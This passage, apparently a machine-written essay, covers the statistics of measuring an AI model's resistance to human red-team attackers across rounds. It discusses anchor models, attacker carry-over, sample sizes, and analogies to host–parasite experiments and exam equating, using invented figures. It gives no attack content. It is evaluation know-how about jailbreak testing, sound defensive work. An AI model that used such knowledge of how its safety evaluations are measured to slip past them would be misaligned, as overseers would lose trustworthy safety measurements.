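The old model hasn't changed since round 1, so the rise in its fooling rate from 30% to 48% (18 percentage points, or 0.77 in log-odds) comes from the attackers. The same attackers did 18 points worse against the new model, which measures the model's improvement. The two changes cancel, so the fooling rate stays at 30%.

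Both estimates depend on the old model's 48% rate in round 2. If chance had lowered it to 42%, the developer would have reported a 12-point change in the attackers and a 12-point improvement in the model. An error in the anchor's rate therefore doesn't make the two estimates contradict each other.

The 18 points attributed to the attackers also depend on who the developer invited. If returning attackers had made 80% of the attempts, the old model's rate would have been about 55% and the new model's about 37%. Retraining would then have appeared to make the model worse in the ordinary comparison between rounds, even though the new model's rate would still have been 18 points lower than the old model's.

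### How large is the improvement?

The new model is harder to break, but the size of the improvement depends on how the developer expresses it. The break rate fell by the same number of percentage points for both groups of attackers. As a share of the old rate, the drop is much larger for new attackers, who now need twice as many attempts per break, than for returning attackers, who need 43% more. The groups still differ in log-odds, but by less.

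The choice matters most when the developer wants to predict a rate that nobody measured, such as how often the original round 1 attackers would have broken the new model. Subtracting 18 points from their 30% gives 12%, subtracting 0.77 in log-odds gives 17%, and reducing the rate by 37.5% gives 19%. The new recruits' results are probably the better basis for the prediction, because the original attackers had about as much success against the old model as the new recruits did. Using the new recruits' figures narrows the predictions to between 12% and 15%.

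Percentage points can also produce impossible answers. An 18-point drop would take someone who broke the old model on 10% of attempts to −8% on the new one. Log-odds avoid this, but combining people of different skill makes a change in log-odds look smaller. If the new model were harder by exactly 0.83 in log-odds for both groups, their combined rates would differ by only 0.79, because the log-odds of an average rate aren't the average of the log-odds. A developer should therefore choose the main measure before seeing the results, and publish all four rates so that readers can calculate the other measures.

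### A regression and its limits

With many attackers and several models, a regression can estimate these effects together:

log-odds of a break = baseline + attacker's own skill + experience − model improvement

The experience term applies only to returning attackers, and the model term only to attempts on the new model. The attacker term describes how much better or worse each attacker does than others with the same experience. If we leave that term out for now and fit the others to the four rates above, we get an experience effect of 1.08 and a model improvement of 0.82. The predicted rates are 61%, 41%, 35% and 19%, each about one percentage point from the real figure.

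This regression assumes that the improvement, in log-odds, is the same for both groups. An extra term could allow it to differ, but detecting the difference in the table (0.94 against 0.73) with 80% power would take about 3,400 independent attempts in each of the four combinations of attackers and model, which is more than most developers could collect.

The attacker terms are useful only if people have attacked more than one model. Suppose ten people attack the old model and ten others attack the new one. Adding 0.5 to the skill of everyone in the second group and 0.5 to the new model's resistance would leave every predicted rate unchanged, so we could not separate the new model's resistance from its attackers' skill, however much data these twenty people produced. Random assignment, as in the trial of synthetic training questions, balances the groups' skill only on average. When one person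 attacks both models, their general skill cancels out of the comparison.

The experience term has a similar weakness. A higher fooling rate among returning attackers in round 2 could mean that practice made them better, or that the better attackers came back. Their round 1 records can help settle this. Suppose the people who later returned had a fooling rate of 38% in round 1, and those who left had a rate of 22%. The returning attackers were then better than average by 0.36 in log-odds before they had any practice. Their rise from 38% to 60% adds another 0.90.

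Some of that 0.90 may not come from practice, because new tools or published advice might have helped everyone between the rounds. The new recruits in round 2 broke the old model on 36% of attempts, compared with 30% for the recruits in round 1, a difference of 0.27 in log-odds. If the developer recruited both groups in the same way, and if outside help benefited experienced people as much as beginners, practice accounts for the remaining 0.62.

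None of this would be possible if one unchanging team attacked only the newest model in each round. Each new round would add one round of experience, move the date forward and bring in the next model version, so the three columns in the data would rise in step. A regression program would have to drop two of the three terms or make an assumption that the data can't check. (Demographers have the same difficulty with age, date and year of birth, since any two of them determine the third.)

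In the invented study, the anchor lets the developer separate the effect of the model version from that of the date, and the new recruits do the same for the effect of experience. With an anchor but no new recruits, the developer could still measure the model's improvement, but couldn't tell whether attackers had improved through practice or outside help.

### How many attackers?

A standard formula gives the number of independent attempts needed on each model:

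n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% two-sided significance test, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 48% and 30%, the formula gives 111. A slightly more careful version, which calculates the test's margin from the two rates combined, gives 114.

Attempts by the same person aren't independent, though, because a skilled attacker succeeds often and someone who finds a trick will use it again. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the usual correction for clustered data to AI testing. The correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten attempts per attacker and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, which raises the requirement from 114 attempts to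 about 320, made by 32 attackers.

Having each attacker make more attempts does little to reduce the number of attackers the study needs. With 50 attempts each instead of ten, it would still need about 25 attackers, who would make over 1,200 attempts in total on each model. Even with unlimited attempts, it would need at least 23 attackers.

Kaur has a stricter rule for attackers who adapt. A hundred messages from one expert, each based on the last answer, count as one trial, and an independent repeat means starting again with a different person. That amounts to a correlation of 1, so the invented study would need 114 attackers per model. The rule makes sense for one long search for a single break. It seems too strict for ten separate attempts on ten different tasks, but a correlation of 0.2 is only a guess until a pilot study measures it.

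On the other hand, 320 is a cautious figure for a study in which everyone attacks both models, because it is calculated as if each person's success on one model were unrelated to their success on the other. If people's skill on the two models had a correlation of 0.5, about 205 attempts on each would be enough, and with a perfect correlation, about 90. But the developer also wants to compare the old model's rates in rounds 1 and 2, and half the attackers change between rounds. It is safer to plan for 320 in both rounds, especially since the developer can't enlarge round 1 later.

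A sample of this size can show that the model improved, but it doesn't measure the improvement precisely. With 320 clustered attempts on each model, the 95% confidence interval around the 18-point fall runs from about 6 to 30 points. Halving its width would take four times as many attackers. Getting reliable results for returning and new attackers separately would take about twice as many attackers as the current sample, because each group would need to be roughly as large as the whole sample is now.

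Studying rare breaks takes many more prompts. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with a two-sided test at 80% power requires 4,670 independent prompts per model. The same clustering would raise that to about 13,000. A developer whose model breaks this rarely may have to settle for an upper bound on the rate.

### Frozen hosts and frozen parasites

Biologists have long had to deal with two sides that change together. Parasites evolve to infect their hosts and hosts evolve to resist them, so the infection rate can stay level while both change. To measure change in one, researchers need a fixed version of the other. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (2008), by Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, gives the example of myxoma, a virus that kills rabbits. Researchers tested virus samples from different years on the same reference line of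 rabbits, and tested wild rabbits from different years against reference strains of the virus.

A time-shift experiment preserves organisms and tests them against opponents from their past, present and future. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, collected leaves from eight trees in an English park once a month from June to September and froze them. They later extracted the bacteria living inside the leaves and the phages, viruses that infect bacteria. On average, 90% of the bacteria resisted phages from the same tree and month in July, and 89% did in September.

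Those two figures are the biological equivalent of 30% followed by 30%. But the September bacteria resisted July's phages better than the July bacteria had. They also resisted earlier phages from their own tree about 11 percentage points more often than current ones. So the bacteria had become more resistant, and the phages had kept up.

Koskella and Parr showed that the old phages could infect July's bacteria, so the phages weren't simply scarce or weak. But they couldn't rule out turnover. The mix of species may have changed over the summer, in which case some September bacteria resisted July's phages because they had never been suitable hosts. A developer has much the same problem when experienced attackers leave and new recruits use different methods.

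Biologists can freeze both hosts and parasites, but a developer can freeze only the model. Stored attacks can't replace frozen attackers, because they can't adapt to a model they weren't developed against. The old model's rate in round 2 corresponds to the result of testing old hosts against parasites from their future. The analysis can also be very similar. *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race*, a study of bacteria and phages, used a logistic regression with a term for whether the phage came from the host's past, present or future, and allowed for differences between replicates and time points.

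Time-shift experiments also give a reason to doubt old anchors. In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from layers of mud in a Belgian pond. Each layer covered two to four years. Parasites from the same layer as the fleas infected 65% of them on average, compared with 55% for parasites from the older layer below and 57% for those from the newer layer above. The later parasites had adapted to later fleas and lost some of their ability to infect earlier ones.

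Human attackers might do the same. If the round 2 attackers had forgotten, or stopped trying, some tricks that worked only on the old model, they might have broken that model on 42% of attempts instead of 48%, and the study would have understated the new model's improvement by six points. Gandon and colleagues show that steady escalation and this kind of cycling look alike over short intervals but differ over longer ones. A recent anchor is therefore safer than an old one, but a good result with a recent anchor doesn't prove that the method will still work in three years.

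The pond study also illustrates why a group needs several attackers. Decaestecker and colleagues found a significant difference between past, present and future parasites in an experiment with three parasite samples per layer, but not in another with only one. They suspected that large differences between individual parasite samples had obscured the pattern.

### Exams with questions in common

Testing organisations face a version of the problem even closer to the invented study. They use new questions each year, and a different group of students answers them. If scores go up, the students may be better or the questions easier. Many organisations therefore repeat some questions, called anchor items, from one year to the next.

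In an example from Kolen's *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (1988), one group averages 72 on a 100-question test, and another averages 77 on a new version. On the 20 questions that appear in both versions, the first group gets 65% right and the second gets 75%. The second group seems to be better by ten points but scored only five points higher, so the new version looks about five points harder.

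The invented study uses the same subtraction. The attackers improved by 18 points on the old model, but the overall fooling rate did not change, so the new model is 18 points harder to fool. Kolen warns that this reasoning greatly oversimplifies, and that a full analysis could even reverse the conclusion. The reasoning is better supported in the invented study because the same people attack both models in round 2, while each group in his example takes only one version of the test.

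The difference matters if a developer tries to save money by having round 2 attackers spend only a little time on the anchor. The common questions have to represent the whole test. Kolen describes two groups that are equally good overall but have opposite strengths, one scoring 70% and 80% on two types of question and the other 80% and 70%. If three quarters of the common questions are of the first type, the second group appears five points better. An anchor model that is weak against only one kind of attack distorts the comparison in the same way. If the old model is vulnerable mainly to role-play, and attackers have since become much better at misleading models over long conversations, their results on the anchor would reflect little of that improvement.

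The *equate Package Vignette*, the documentation for a statistical program, describes the usual assumption that the anchor accounts for all the difference in ability between the groups. *The Use of Two Anchors in Nonequivalent Groups With Anchor Test* (Moses, Deng and Zhang, 2010) discusses a recurring concern that a single anchor gives biased results when the groups are very different, or when the anchor is only weakly related to what the tests measure. One remedy is to use two anchors.

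A developer could do this by having attackers face two old models in both rounds. Suppose the round 1 attackers broke the second old model on 50% of attempts. If the round 2 attackers are better by 0.77 against every model, they should break it on about 68%. A result near 68% would support the idea of a single general skill, while a result near 50% would suggest that attackers had learned something specific to the first old model.

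Test designers also have to decide which students a comparison is meant to describe. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists the main ways of collecting data for such comparisons. In all but one, the target is the single population that takes the tests. In the design with different groups and an anchor, the researcher has to choose the target population. Similarly, a developer who wants to know how well the model resists beginners should use the new attackers' results, and one who worries about persistent experts should use the returning attackers' results.

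### What can still go wrong

Carry-over is the most immediate threat, as it was when Redwood rotated its contractors. Random order can't remove the effect of tricks that people learned in round 1 and that work only on the old model. If such tricks raised the returning attackers' success rate on the old model by 12 points, that rate would have been 48% without them, and the true gap between the models for these attackers would be six points instead of 18. The developer also trained the new model on these attackers' breaks, so it may resist them better than it resists other people.

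Both effects would make the gap wider for returning attackers than for new ones. In the invented results, the gap isn't wider for returning attackers on any of the three measures, so there is no sign of a serious problem. If the two groups' results had disagreed, the new attackers' gap would have been more trustworthy, because those attackers were held out from training and had never encountered either model.

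Evidence from exams suggests examining what returning participants did before. A study of a professional licensing test, listed in NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), found that the adjustment between two versions of the test was essentially the same for repeat and first-time test takers. But the results differed substantially once the researchers divided the repeaters by which version they had taken before. A developer could therefore recruit a third group who had attacked some other model, and who would have general skill but no special knowledge of the anchor.

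If the old model was public, even new recruits may use attacks that people posted between the rounds. Suppose posted attacks account for ten percentage points of the new attackers' 36% success rate against the old model, and the developer has blocked all of them in the new one. Without them, the rates would be 26% against the old model and 18% against the new one, a gap of eight points. The other ten points are a real benefit if actual attackers would have used the posts, but they don't show that the new model is harder to break with an original attack. The developer could label each break by whether it resembles a published one, and report the gap with and without those that do. A better precaution is to keep a second anchor that was never released.

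Attackers can also drop out during round 2, most likely while failing against the stronger model. Suppose half of the new attackers break the new model on 26% of attempts and the other half on 10%, for an average of 18%. If the weaker half give up halfway through their time on it, the measured rate rises to about 21%, which understates the improvement by about three points. The developer could reduce this distortion by paying people for their time as well as for successful attacks. Comparing each person's results on the two models would also help, as long as the developer reports who left and which model they were attacking.

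The checkers who confirm breaks can change too, and their mistakes distort the measured rates, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues. If checkers accept 90% of real breaks and 5% of failed attacks, true rates of 48% and 30% are measured as about 46% and 31%, so even consistent mistakes shrink the gap. If the checkers become stricter between rounds, the attackers will seem to have learned less than they did. The developer can guard against this by mixing some round 1 attempts into the round 2 checking, without telling the checkers which are which.

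Finally, the old model may no longer be usable. Outside researchers usually lose access when a company retires a version. Saving the model's weights isn't enough if its instructions, filters or software tools have changed, because attackers interact with the whole system. A developer could run a fixed set of prompts through the old model in each round to check that it still answers the same way.

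If no version can stay available for long, each round can use the previous model as its anchor. Round 3 would compare models 2 and 3, round 4 would compare models 3 and 4, and the developer would add up the improvements in log-odds. Testing organisations link successive versions of an exam in a similar way. The uncertainty in the total grows with each link. With samples of the size above, one link has a standard error of about 0.28, and a chain of four has a standard error of about 0.55 if the links' errors are independent. An occasional direct comparison with a much older model would help to check the total.

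That check works only while the older model is still hard enough to break. Kaur recommends measuring how often a testing method succeeds against a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour, since failure to break a new model means little if the attackers couldn't have broken a weak one either. An anchor can serve this purpose, but if nearly everyone breaks it, its success rate will barely rise as attackers improve. If attackers already succeed on 97% of attempts, a further gain in skill of 0.77 raises the rate to only 98.6%, a change that a study of this size would almost certainly miss.
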